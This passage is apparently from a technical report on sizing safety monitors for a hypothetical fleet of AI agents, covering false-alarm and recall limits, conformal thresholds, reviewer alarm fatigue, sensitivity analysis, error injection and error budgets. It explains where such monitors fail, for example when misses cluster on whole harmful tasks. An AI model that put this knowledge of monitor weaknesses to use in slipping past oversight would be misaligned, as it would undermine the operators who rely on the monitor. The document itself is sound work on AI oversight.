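In practice, false alarms within a task probably aren't independent. A task that legitimately handles passwords may look suspicious at every step, while another may never do so. In the extreme case, all the false alarms fall on the same few tasks, and the limit per check goes back up to 0.73%. The permitted rate per check is therefore between 0.015% and 0.73%, and the operator can't narrow that range without testing the monitor on whole tasks.

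*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a way to set the alarm threshold without estimating how the checks depend on each other. The monitor gives each step a safety score and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The false-alarm risk is the probability that this happens at any point in a safe sequence. To keep it below a limit $\varepsilon$, the developer collects $n$ safe sequences and finds, for each candidate threshold, the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ of them with at least one alarm. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

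$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

The added $1/(n+1)$ allows for the possibility that the next sequence is a false alarm. At the fleet's limit of 0.0073, the developer needs at least 136 safe tasks, even if none of them sets off the alarm. Each sequence counts once, however many steps it has, so correlations between steps don't matter.

The guarantee holds only if live tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It also holds only on average over the sets of sequences the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter version of the method limits how often this happens by setting a more cautious threshold.

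The paper compares this method with *e-valuator*, which tracks how much more likely the scores so far would be in a bad sequence than in a good one. Its basic version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches $1/\varepsilon$, which would be 137 for the fleet. In theory, this keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for sequences of any length. But developers have to estimate the ratio from data, and on maths solutions written by a small Mistral model, the basic version exceeded false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. The single threshold stayed within its limits and raised alarms earlier.

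Controlling false alarms this way doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything, because a threshold so low that the alarm never sounds would satisfy every limit. How much the monitor catches depends on the quality of its scores. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using the writing model's own token probabilities caught about half. The strictest limit in that comparison was 5%, about seven times the fleet's.

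### The region of acceptable operating points

A graph can show both limits, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 100%. A perfect monitor would be in the top left corner. The recall floor is a horizontal line at 94.7%, and the false-alarm ceiling is a vertical line at 0.73%. The acceptable operating points lie above the recall floor and to the left of the false-alarm ceiling, in a narrow strip in the top left corner.

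Each monitor traces a curve on this graph. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the strictest threshold flags nothing, and moves up and to the right as the developer loosens the threshold, until the monitor flags everything. Any threshold that puts the monitor inside the strip is acceptable. If the curve passes below the strip, the monitor has no acceptable threshold, and adjusting it only replaces one violation with another.

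On the StepShield figures, the GPT-4.1-mini judge is above the recall floor but far over the false-alarm ceiling. The o4-mini judge is just over the ceiling and some way below the floor. If no available monitor meets both limits, the operator has to redesign the system to loosen them. For example, the o4-mini judge would qualify if reviewers could handle 25 alarms a day and the other safeguards stopped 70% of harmful tasks instead of 50%, which would lower the required recall to 0.88. The operator could also put a second check between the monitor and the reviewers, or stop monitoring tasks that can do little damage. If the limit is one incident a year, even a perfect monitor can't meet it.

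### When is an alarm worth raising?

The ceiling so far takes the number of reviewers as given, but the operator could hire more. Suppose a correct flag gains $G$ on average and a false one costs $D$. If a share $p$ of flags are correct, the average flag is worth $pG-(1-p)D$, so flagging pays when

$$p > \frac{D}{G+D}$$

If a correct flag saves the fleet \$20,000 and a false one costs \$20 in review time and delay, the break-even precision is about 0.1%. The GPT-4.1-mini judge's precision is higher, at 0.17%, even though it raises nearly eight times as many alarms as the reviewers can handle. An operator who believed these figures should hire more reviewers. If a correct flag saves only \$5,000, the break-even precision rises to 0.4% and the judge costs more than it saves.

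This rule is well established in medicine. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it for a doctor who gains $P$ by treating a sick patient and loses $L$ by treating a healthy one. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $L/(L+P)$. A test is useful only if its result could move the patient's probability of disease across that threshold.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease before the test. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between.

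The same reasoning shows which of the fleet's tasks to monitor. Ignoring the cost of running the monitor, the two thresholds, expressed as odds that a task is harmful, are

$$\text{lower} = \frac{\phi D}{\rho G}, \qquad \text{upper} = \frac{(1-\phi)D}{(1-\rho)G}$$

With the GPT-4.1-mini judge and the \$20,000 figure, monitoring a type of task is worth the cost only if more than about 1 in 17,000 tasks of that type are harmful. If more than about 1 in 50 are harmful, people should review every task, because the judge's misses would cost more than the extra reviews.

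The break-even rule can mislead a developer who applies it only to a monitor's overall precision. A batch of alarms can be worth reviewing on average and still include thousands that aren't. To set the threshold, the developer should look at the least suspicious tasks that the monitor still flags and check whether enough of them are harmful to justify review.

Vickers and Elkin built the rule into a score for comparing tests in 2006, in a method called decision curve analysis. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, the score is

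$$\text{net benefit} = \rho\pi - \phi(1-\pi)w$$

where $w$ is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which someone would act. In the fleet's terms, $w$ is $D/G$, or 1/1,000 with the \$20,000 figure. The GPT-4.1-mini judge then has a net benefit of 39 per million tasks, which means it is worth as much as catching 39 harmful tasks with no false alarms. The o4-mini judge misses more but has a net benefit of 79. The order reverses only if catching one harmful task is worth more than about 6,400 false alarms.

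People will disagree about $w$, so analysts plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compare it with the net benefit of acting on every case or on none. The recall floor is still needed, because the o4-mini judge comes out ahead in this comparison but would still let more than five incidents a year through.

### When the alarm goes to a language model

A monitor can also send its alarm back to the model doing the work, so that the model rechecks itself. Researchers can directly measure the benefit and harm of doing this. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open-weights models solve maths problems step by step, writing down their confidence after each step. Theron then cut solutions off partway, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The low confidence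 served as an alarm, sometimes after a wrong step and sometimes when the solution so far was sound.

In the table, the gain is the increase in correct final answers when the flagged step was wrong, and the loss is the decrease when it was right. The first three columns of figures are for models told to recheck their work when confidence was below 50%.

| Model | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Break-even precision | Break-even without the instruction |
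|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% | 67.3% |

A monitor whose flags are right 40% of the time would therefore help Qwen and harm Llama. Mistral needs the most precise monitor because it rarely fixes an error even after a warning, so a correct flag gains little. The required precision depends on how well the model receiving an alarm can act on it.

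The exact percentages are less reliable. Phi-4's 20.5% is based on only 18 sound partial solutions, and the loss used to calculate it isn't statistically significant. The baseline is also a forced confidence of 95% rather than the model left alone. Without the recheck instruction, Llama fixed more errors with its own confidence figures than with the forced 95%. If its own figures are the baseline, its gain falls from 10.2 points to 7.4, which would raise its break-even from 56% to about 64% if the loss stayed the same.

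The calculation also assumes a single flag at the right step. Theron points out that if a solution's first error is in the sixth step, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 22.6% chance of interrupting one of the five correct steps before it. These thresholds are far above the fleet's 0.1% because a false alarm here can spoil a correct solution, whereas on the fleet it takes a few minutes of someone's time.

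### How people respond to poor alarms

Reviewers may handle the 7,000th false alarm of the year less carefully than the first, although the fleet's calculation assumes equal care. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which human operators respond to fewer alarms as more of them prove false.

The best-known figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who reviewed experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids. They concluded that people do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid at all. There are several problems with using this figure as a minimum standard for monitors.

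*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which puts the reliability threshold closer to 75%, notes that people may keep relying on an aid that falls below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. How much they rely on it may also depend on how obvious its errors are.

Exceeding the threshold doesn't ensure good results either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made decisions with help from an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if both kinds of case were equally common. They combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

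The more basic objection is that a single reliability figure doesn't show what the operator experiences. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people respond to alarms according to how often the alarms are right, and to silence according to how often silence is right. For every 10-point increase in precision, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. On the fleet, a monitor at the ceiling is right on about 99.3% of tasks, far above 70%, but only 1.3% of its alarms are true, so the 70% figure isn't enough to judge whether the monitor is good enough.

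Schuler's results are partly reassuring for the fleet. People checked alarms for themselves more often when precision was lower, which is what a reviewer is supposed to do. However, in an experiment where participants had a second task, they accepted less accurate decisions about the alarms so that they could give the other task more attention. Reviewers with other work may do the same.

At the false-alarm ceiling, reviewers see about 76 false alarms for every true one. If they get used to this and wrongly dismiss one true alarm in ten, the chance that an alarm on a harmful task leads to a timely interruption falls from 0.95 to about 0.86. Even a monitor with perfect recall would then leave the fleet above its target of five incidents a year. The operator should therefore measure the chance of timely interruption with reviewers working through a realistic queue, and lower the ceiling if they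 start to miss real cases.

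## Which inputs and components matter most to the result?

An operator who wants fewer incidents can buy a better monitor, speed up interruptions or tighten the agents' permissions. The operator can also spend money on finding out how common harmful tasks are. *Sensitivity analysis* helps the operator choose between these options by calculating how much the end result changes when an input or a component's accuracy changes.

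### Small changes around the baseline

The simplest analysis changes one input slightly and holds the others fixed. For the fleet, this means differentiating the formula for incidents a year, $R = N\pi(1-s)(1-\rho r)$, at the baseline of five incidents:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \rho} = -N\pi(1-s)r = -47.5$$
$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r} = -N\pi(1-s)\rho = -47.4$$
$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s} = -N\pi(1-\rho r) = -10$$

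Raising recall ($\rho$) by one percentage point prevents about 0.48 incidents a year, and raising the rate of timely interruption ($r$) by a point prevents about as many. Raising the share of harmful tasks that the other safeguards stop ($s$) by a point prevents only 0.10, because the monitor and the interruption would have stopped nine out of ten of those tasks anyway. Tightening permissions to raise $s$ is still the better purchase if a point of $s$ costs less than about a fifth as much as a point of recall.

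*Elasticity* puts the same information in percentages. It is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the input:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{x}{R}\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}$$

Whether recall matters more than the other safeguards depends on whether the operator describes them by their successes or their failures. For the fleet, the elasticity is 1 for the base rate, −1 for $s$ and −9 for recall, which makes recall look nine times as important as the other safeguards. When the same components are described by their failures, the elasticity is 0.5 for the monitor's miss rate and 1 for the share of harmful tasks that get past the other safeguards. Halving the misses brings the fleet down to 3.75 incidents a year, while halving the share that gets past the other safeguards brings it down to 2.5. Both sets of elasticities are correct. Recall's is so large because a 1% rise,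 from 0.947 to 0.957, eliminates almost a fifth of the remaining misses. For components that are already good, elasticities based on failures are probably the better guide to how hard an improvement will be.

Reliability engineers also use *Birnbaum importance*, which is the system's failure probability when a component is certain to fail minus its failure probability when the component is certain to work. A harmful task on the fleet becomes an incident with probability $(1-s)(1-\rho r)$. This probability is 0.5 with a monitor that catches nothing and 0.025 with a perfect one, so the monitor's Birnbaum importance is 0.475. The other safeguards' is 0.10. Multiplying these values by 100 harmful tasks a year gives the derivatives again, because the formula is linear in each input.

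Birnbaum importance does not account for how well a component already works, and therefore for how much it could improve. Perfecting the monitor would prevent only 2.5 of the fleet's five incidents, while perfecting the other safeguards would prevent all five.

A team without a formula can get a similar measure by switching a component off. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) examined a verifier that accepts or rejects an agent's finished work. On the same 229 retail tasks, the system would have passed wrong results as finished work in 57% of cases without the verifier, and did so in 21% with it. The verifier rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones.

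### One input at a time over its plausible range

Derivatives don't account for how uncertain each input is. The next analysis varies each input across the range the operator considers plausible while holding the others at baseline. The ranges, like the fleet, are invented.

| Input | Baseline | Plausible range | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.0001 | 0.00003 to 0.001 | 1.5 to 50 |
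| Timely interruption | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 9.75 to 3.12 |
| Recall | 0.947 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 7.25 to 3.45 |
| Share stopped by other safeguards | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7 to 3 |

The base rate matters far more than anything else. At the top of its range, 500 harmful tasks a year reach the monitor, and meeting the target of five incidents requires $\rho r$ to reach 0.99. Since $r$ is only 0.95, even perfect recall would leave 25 incidents. The required recall reaches 1.00 at a base rate of 0.0002, twice the assumed rate. At the bottom of the range, a recall of 0.70 would be enough.

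Improving the monitor is therefore sometimes the wrong choice. Raising recall to 0.98 would prevent about 1.5 incidents a year if the assumed base rate is right, but would fall far short of the target if the true rate is 0.001, so it makes sense to check the base rate first. At a rate of 0.001, a random sample of 5,000 tasks would contain about five harmful ones, so if careful reviewers found none, the operator could almost rule out that rate. Distinguishing a rate of 0.0001 from 0.0002 would take a much larger sample. If the base rate is 0.001, the operator could keep the current monitor and restrict the agents until the other safeguards stop 95% of harmful tasks.

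### All inputs at once

If all four inputs in the table are at their worst values, the fleet has about 165 incidents a year. Adding the four separate increases to the baseline of five gives 59, an underestimate because the inputs multiply. For example, raising recall from 0.90 to 0.98 prevents 3.8 incidents a year at the assumed base rate, but 38 at the highest one.

*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together, drawing each from a probability distribution. The most commonly used measures are probably those based on variance, according to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023). Among these are the *Sobol indices*, which divide the variance of the result among the inputs. For an input $x_i$, with $x_{\sim i}$ standing for all the others,

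$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[R \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

The *first-order index* $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the operator learned the true value of $x_i$. The *total index* $T_i$ is the share that would remain, on average, if the operator learned everything except $x_i$. The total index also counts $x_i$'s effects in combination with other inputs, so single-input results may mislead when the gap between the two indices is large.

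For the fleet, suppose that the base rate is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale and the other inputs are spread evenly over theirs. The formula then gives:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Timely interruption | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share stopped by other safeguards | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Recall | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Interactions between inputs account for about an eighth of the variance, and recall's total index is twice its first-order index. The average across all combinations is about 19 incidents a year, and only about 28% of combinations meet the target of five.

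Sobol indices measure how much the uncertainty about an input contributes to the uncertainty about the result, so recall's index of 0.04 doesn't mean that the monitor hardly matters. If the operator knew the monitor's recall exactly, recall's index would be zero, yet switching the monitor off would still raise incidents from five to 50. The indices are best for deciding what to measure next, while derivatives and Birnbaum importance are more useful for deciding what to improve.

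The fleet's formula is simple enough to solve by hand, but most systems need sampling. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) describes the most popular procedure, which Saltelli proposed:

1. Draw two independent tables, A and B, each with $n$ rows. Every row is a random set of values for all the inputs.
2. For each input $i$, make a copy of B and replace that input's column with the one from A. Call this table $C_i$.
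3. Run the model on every row of every table, which takes $n(d+2)$ runs for $d$ inputs.
4. Compare the results $y$ row by row:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{2\sum y^A\left(y^{C_i}-y^B\right)}{\sum\left(y^A-y^B\right)^2}, \qquad \hat{T}_i = \frac{\sum\left(y^{C_i}-y^B\right)^2}{\sum\left(y^A-y^B\right)^2}$$

Each row of $C_i$ differs from the same row of B only in input $i$, so the squared differences between their results measure the full effect of input $i$, including its interactions with other inputs. Each row of $C_i$ shares only input $i$ with the same row of A, so any correlation between their results must come from input $i$ alone.

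The number of rows has to be large. In an example from *The QUESO Library, User's Manual* (2016), the estimates varied widely below 5,000 samples and stabilized above 10,000. With 10,000 rows, analyzing the fleet's four inputs takes 60,000 runs. A formula can be run that many times in a moment, but this could be impractical if each run is a real agent doing a real task.

The procedure also draws each input independently. If the operator raises recall by loosening the monitor's threshold, reviewers get more false alarms and may respond more slowly, so high recall tends to come with a lower $r$. Independent draws would include combinations of recall and $r$ that the operator could not achieve.

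### Injecting errors into the system

Often a team can't write the formula because nobody knows how the rest of the system will react to a component's mistakes. The team can instead run an experiment in which it replaces the component with a stand-in that gives the known right answers, adds errors at controlled rates, and records the error rate at which the end-to-end result crosses the target.

*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021) is an early proposal for setting requirements for the components of self-driving cars. Such a car builds a *world model*, a description of the position and motion of everything around it, and uses it to plan a route. In a simulated traffic scenario, the true world model is available. At each time step the tester adds an error to it, the planner acts on the faulty version, and the simulator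 works out what happens next. A sequence of errors counts as safe if the car never comes within a set distance of another object. After many runs, the tester can draw a boundary around the safe sequences and use it to set requirements for the components that build the world model, such as how far the car may misjudge its own position and how far ahead it has to detect objects.

The requirements differ between scenarios. Singh and colleagues suggest that detecting objects on a highway requires both high recall and high precision, while high recall may be enough in a pedestrian zone. They also warn that errors can interact, so changing one parameter at a time may miss unsafe combinations. They propose a method but report no measured thresholds, and they say the resulting requirements would still need testing on real roads.

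To test whether a module caused a failure, its replacement has to be correct, not just safe. *MoDitector* (2025) replaced modules of a simulated driving system to check which of them had caused safety violations. Replacing the perception module's output with true data prevented 89.2% of the violations blamed on that module. For the planning and control modules, the replacement was immediate braking, which prevented 100% of the violations blamed on them. This is weaker evidence, because braking could prevent many collisions that the planner didn't cause.

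In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), the accuracy required of a judge inside a language-model system depended on how the system used its scores. CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, wrote several candidate database queries, and a simulated judge that knew the right answer scored them. The judge returned the true score $v$ with probability $\tau$ and the inverted score $1-v$ otherwise. Using the scores to choose among candidates beat taking the model's default output only once $\tau$ reached about 0.8. Tree search, a more elaborate method that uses the scores to decide which partial query to extend, did worse than the simpler methods when $\tau$ was 0.8 or below, then improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook them.

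A sharp rise like this makes the threshold easy to see, but not every system shows such a rise. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model answered questions using documents found by a search component. Increasing the noise in the search results from 10% to 30% gradually lowered the average answer score from 0.548 to 0.442. When the score falls gradually, the acceptable noise level has to be set from the end-to-end target.

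Testing the system with an error-free stand-in for a component is worth doing first, because it shows whether any improvement to that component could be enough. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of relevant documents that reached the model. Retrieval began to help once that share reached a threshold between 0.2 and 1.0, depending on the task and the model. Even with perfect documents, the system failed on up to 12.6% of samples that the model could solve without any documents, and a better search component can't fix those failures.

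The effect of errors also depends on where they enter the system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, injected errors into six arrangements of cooperating language-model agents that answered questions requiring facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the errors entered at one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received the same errors. A team that tests by corrupting one component at a time could therefore badly underestimate the effect of errors in a source that several components rely on. On the fleet, such a source might be a task summary that both the monitor and the reviewers read.

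Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the system's response from measurements on single agents. They compared runs with and without an injected error and fitted two matrices for each agent. Matrix $A$ describes how errors from upstream change what the agent reads, and matrix $M$ describes how that changes what it writes. For a chain of two agents, the predicted change in the final output is

$$\hat{y} = M_2A_2M_1A_1z$$

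where $z$ is the size of the injected error in each of four categories, such as factual errors and irrelevance. This is the chain rule from calculus with measured coefficients. The predictions put the test conditions in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). A single matrix fitted from the injected error straight to the final output managed 0.36 to 0.58. But the typical error in the predicted size of the change was only slightly smaller, at 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. The method looks useful for deciding which agent to fix first. Deriving a numerical requirement from it would be much riskier.

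### Why random errors can mislead

Most of these experiments control the number of errors, but the pattern of errors can matter as much. The simulated judge in the database experiment erred at random. Chen and colleagues then tested real judges, including a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge that could see what each query returned. With this judge, tree search got 66.0% of the questions right, while simply choosing the best-scored candidate got 67.0%. Tree search had no advantage even though the judge scored the correct query above the wrong one in 90.0% of test pairs, which seems accurate enough for tree search to pay off. Another judge had a slightly lower measured accuracy, 88.5%, and reached 70.3% with the simple method.

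With 400 questions, some of these differences could be chance. The two accuracies also measure different things, since one is the share of scores left uninverted and the other is the share of pairs in the right order. Still, a real judge that scores a certain kind of wrong query too highly will probably do so again, and a search for high scores is likely to find such queries.

Suppose each harmful task in the fleet contains three harmful steps, and the monitor only has to flag one of them. In an experiment with random misses, a 37% miss rate per step would look acceptable, because the monitor would miss all three steps in only 5% of tasks. But if the real monitor misses either every step of a task or none, it will miss 37% of tasks, and the fleet will have about 20 incidents a year instead of five.

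A checker's errors may also cluster on the cases where other components fail. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated a panel of workers who vote on each case. In one case in ten, a shared failure raised each worker's error rate from 20% to 80%, and the panel's majority was wrong in 11.57% of cases overall. Having every case checked by a checker that was wrong on 2% of ordinary cases and all shared-failure cases raised the overall error rate to 11.80%. Tests on ordinary cases alone would have shown only the checker's 2% error rate.

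Artificial errors can also be too mild. In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos (2026) lowered a search component's recall from 1.0 to 0.4, and the quality of a language model's answers barely changed. The component still returned documents nearly as close to the question as the ones it missed. That result wouldn't carry over to a component whose misses leave the model with nothing useful. Dimitropoulos also describes work by Wang and colleagues in which search systems with similar average recall led to noticeably different answers, because an average can hide very poor results on a minority of hard queries.

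The best remedy is to inject errors that the component actually makes. The team can collect the component's wrong verdicts from a labelled test and replay them on the same cases, or at least make the error rate higher on harder cases. If no such record exists, the errors should at least be plausible. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one important value in an agent's first tool call to another valid one, such as London to Manchester, or a date to one 180 days away. The software accepts the new value, so the agent can notice the mistake only from the result. For a judge that checks another model's work, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how far the two models' errors overlap.

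A team that knows only the error rate can run the experiment twice, once with the errors scattered at random and once with them packed into as few tasks as possible. If the system meets its target both times, this kind of clustering is unlikely to affect whether it meets the target. If it meets the target only with scattered errors, the team needs to find out how the component's real errors cluster before setting a requirement.

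## How is an error budget divided among components and steps?

The fleet's limit of five incidents a year covers incidents from all causes. At the recall derived earlier, the monitor's misses and late interruptions each account for about half of them. That split followed from the interruption rate, which the example took as given. A team that is still designing several parts has to decide how much failure each may contribute.

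Engineers who run internet services use the term *error budget* for the total share of failures allowed over a stated period, which is 100% minus the service's target. A target of 99.9% successful requests in a quarter leaves a budget of 0.1%. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, gives the example of a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99%, which can return 250 errors a day and still meet the target. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that greatly exceeds it has missed chances to add features or cut costs. An agreed budget also helps settle disputes between developers, who want to release changes quickly, and the engineers who keep the service running.

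This model fits the fleet's false blocks well, because each does little harm and the operator can reasonably use up the whole allowance of about 5,000 a year. It fits harmful incidents less well. Google distinguishes between a contacts application that fails to show profile pictures and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and in the second case it would consider shutting the service down. Five incidents a year are also too few to track closely. The quarterly budget is 1.25, and a fleet exactly on target would exceed it, with two or more incidents, in about 36% of quarters.

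### Ready-made failure budgets

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes standard failure budgets for uses of language models. It weights each failure by severity: 3 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low.

| Class of use | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbots | 5 |
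| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes | 100 |

Bajaj sensibly wants legal, compliance and product staff to help assign the class before anyone picks a model. The numbers have little support. Bajaj describes the strictest limit as consistent with the Basel requirements for banks, but cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act instead and shows no calculation linking either one to the limit. The worked example also contains an error. Two failures with a combined weight of 5 in 100,000 credit requests use 5% of the budget by Bajaj's formula, but the paper prints 50% and a warning.

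The fleet shows how far such a class can be from a derived target. If all 100 harmful tasks became critical incidents, they would come to 0.3 weighted failures per 1,000 tasks, less than a third of the strictest budget, so the operator could switch off every safeguard and still comply. The budget also covers only failures that someone notices, and Bajaj found that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents set off no alert.

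In a 2015 SREcon presentation, Google recommended starting with a "reasonable but arbitrary" metric and threshold. This is fair advice for a web service, whose owners can revise the threshold after a few minor failures, but it is harder to defend when each failure may delete a customer's data.

### Adding up the parts

Suppose a system fails only when at least one of its parts fails, and part $i$ fails in a share $e_i$ of cases. Then

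$$\Pr(\text{system fails}) \le e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

If the parts' contributions add up to no more than the budget, the whole system meets its target. This is true no matter how the failures depend on each other, because the sum counts every system failure at least once. If three parts each fail in 1% of cases, the system fails in at most 3% of cases, which happens when the failures never coincide. It fails in 2.97% of cases if the failures are independent, and in 1% if they always coincide.

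This makes addition much safer than the multiplication in the fleet's formula, which assumes independence. If a failure requires several safeguards to fail at once, a team can still use an additive budget by treating them as one part and measuring how often they all fail together.

The sum is only valid if every system failure belongs to some part. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system whose quality score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 and went unnoticed for eleven days. Someone had rebuilt the search index, which changed the similarity scores, and 40% of the top results were irrelevant. The search component still returned documents, the language model still wrote fluent answers, and every health check passed. A budget based on those checks would have shown no failures. Of the 150 incidents Paul and Nandy analysed, 51% involved this kind of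 silent decline.

A budget therefore needs to allow for failures that arise between components, or to measure each contribution by its effect on the final result. *CENTRY* sets separate risk budgets for an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and includes the risk from their interactions in those three budgets. It describes this split as a working convention, since the three sources may not be independent and the system's behaviour alone may not show which one caused a failure.

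### A stage's error rate and its share of the risk

A component's contribution to the system's error rate is the share of all questions that it accepts and gets wrong. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a cascade, in which a cheap model tries each question first and passes it to a more expensive one if its confidence is too low. Suppose the cascade receives 100 questions, and the second model accepts 10 of them and gets two wrong. Its own error rate is 20%, but it contributes only 2% to the system's risk. Each question is accepted by at most one stage, so these contributions add up exactly to the share of all questions that receive a wrong, accepted answer.

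Sun and colleagues use this to turn one limit for the system into a limit for each stage:

1. On 255 sample questions, they build up to eight candidate plans. Each plan divides the total budget by a different rule and sets a confidence threshold for each stage.
2. On 1,000 other questions, they choose the plan with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy and fix its budgets and thresholds.
3. They run the whole cascade on a fresh set of $n$ questions for each stage and count the wrong answers $m$ that the stage accepts. The stage passes if $(m+1)/(n+1)$ is no more than its budget.
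4. They deploy the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, the system switches to a fallback chosen in advance.

If live questions resemble the test questions, the expected risk of the whole procedure stays within the total budget, even when the stages' errors are correlated. The added 1 in step 3 is the same kind of correction as in the method for setting a false-alarm threshold. Because of it, small budgets need a lot of data. With 318 questions, a stage can't pass with a budget below 0.31%, even if it makes no errors. A team that split a 1% budget equally among ten stages would need at least 999 questions for each stage.

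The experiments used three models on three sets of questions, with a total budget of 45%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the results were:

| Stage | Budget | Measured contribution, with the added 1 | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3% | 25.7% | 98% |
| GLM-4-9B | 13.2% | 12.9% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.5% | 2.1% | 38% |
| Whole cascade | 45.0% | 40.6% | |

At a total error budget of 30%, the procedure chose a different plan, and the first two stages exceeded their limits by factors of about 2 and 2.5. A single test of the whole system would also have rejected that plan, but it wouldn't have shown which stages to fix.

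The method of accounting for error is more convincing than the cascade itself. An error budget of 45% would be too high for most purposes, and the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three sets of questions. The cascade's risk was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than that of a cascade certified only as a whole, a difference of only four to six questions out of 300.

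The MMLU figures also cast doubt on the guarantee's main assumption. The cascade's risk was about 40% on the certification sets but 16.7% on the final test set. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the certification and test questions probably differed in difficulty. Here the certification sets overestimated the risk, which is the safer error, but a difference in the other direction would have made the certificate unreliable.

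### Three ways to divide a budget

The simplest division gives every part an equal share. It needs no data, but it ignores how much work each part does and how hard each part is to improve.

The budget can be divided in proportion to *exposure*, the share of cases that each part handles. Suppose one monitor checks 90% of a system's tasks, another checks the remaining 10%, and together they may fail on 3% of all tasks. An equal division lets each monitor fail on 1.5% of all tasks, which is 1.7% of the tasks the first one handles and 15% of the tasks the second one handles. Dividing in proportion to exposure allows them 2.7% and 0.3% of all tasks, so both must meet the same 3% error rate on their own tasks. Division by exposure is a reasonable default when failures are equally harmful in both places.

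The cheapest division also depends on the cost of improvement. Suppose that getting part $i$ down to an error rate $e_i$ costs $k_i/e_i$, so that halving the error doubles the cost. The team wants to minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{e_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i e_i = B$$

where $B$ is the total budget. At the minimum, moving a little of the budget from one part to another saves nothing, so $k_i/e_i^2$ must be the same for every part. This gives

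$$e_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{k_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{k_j}}$$

With a 3% budget and two parts whose costs are $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, the second part gets twice the error allowance of the first:

| Division | First part ($k=1$) | Second part ($k=4$) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5% | 1.5% | 333 |
| In proportion to $k$ | 0.6% | 2.4% | 333 |
| In proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ | 1% | 2% | 300 |

Giving the expensive part four times the allowance goes too far and costs exactly as much as dividing the budget equally. If the parts handle different shares $w_i$ of the cases, the error rates that minimize total cost are proportional to $\sqrt{k_i/w_i}$.

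The 10% saving depends on the assumed cost curve. If every halving of the error cost the same amount, the cheapest division would be 0.6% and 2.4%. Real components may also have a minimum error rate that no amount of spending can lower. Google warns that one step up in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the step before.

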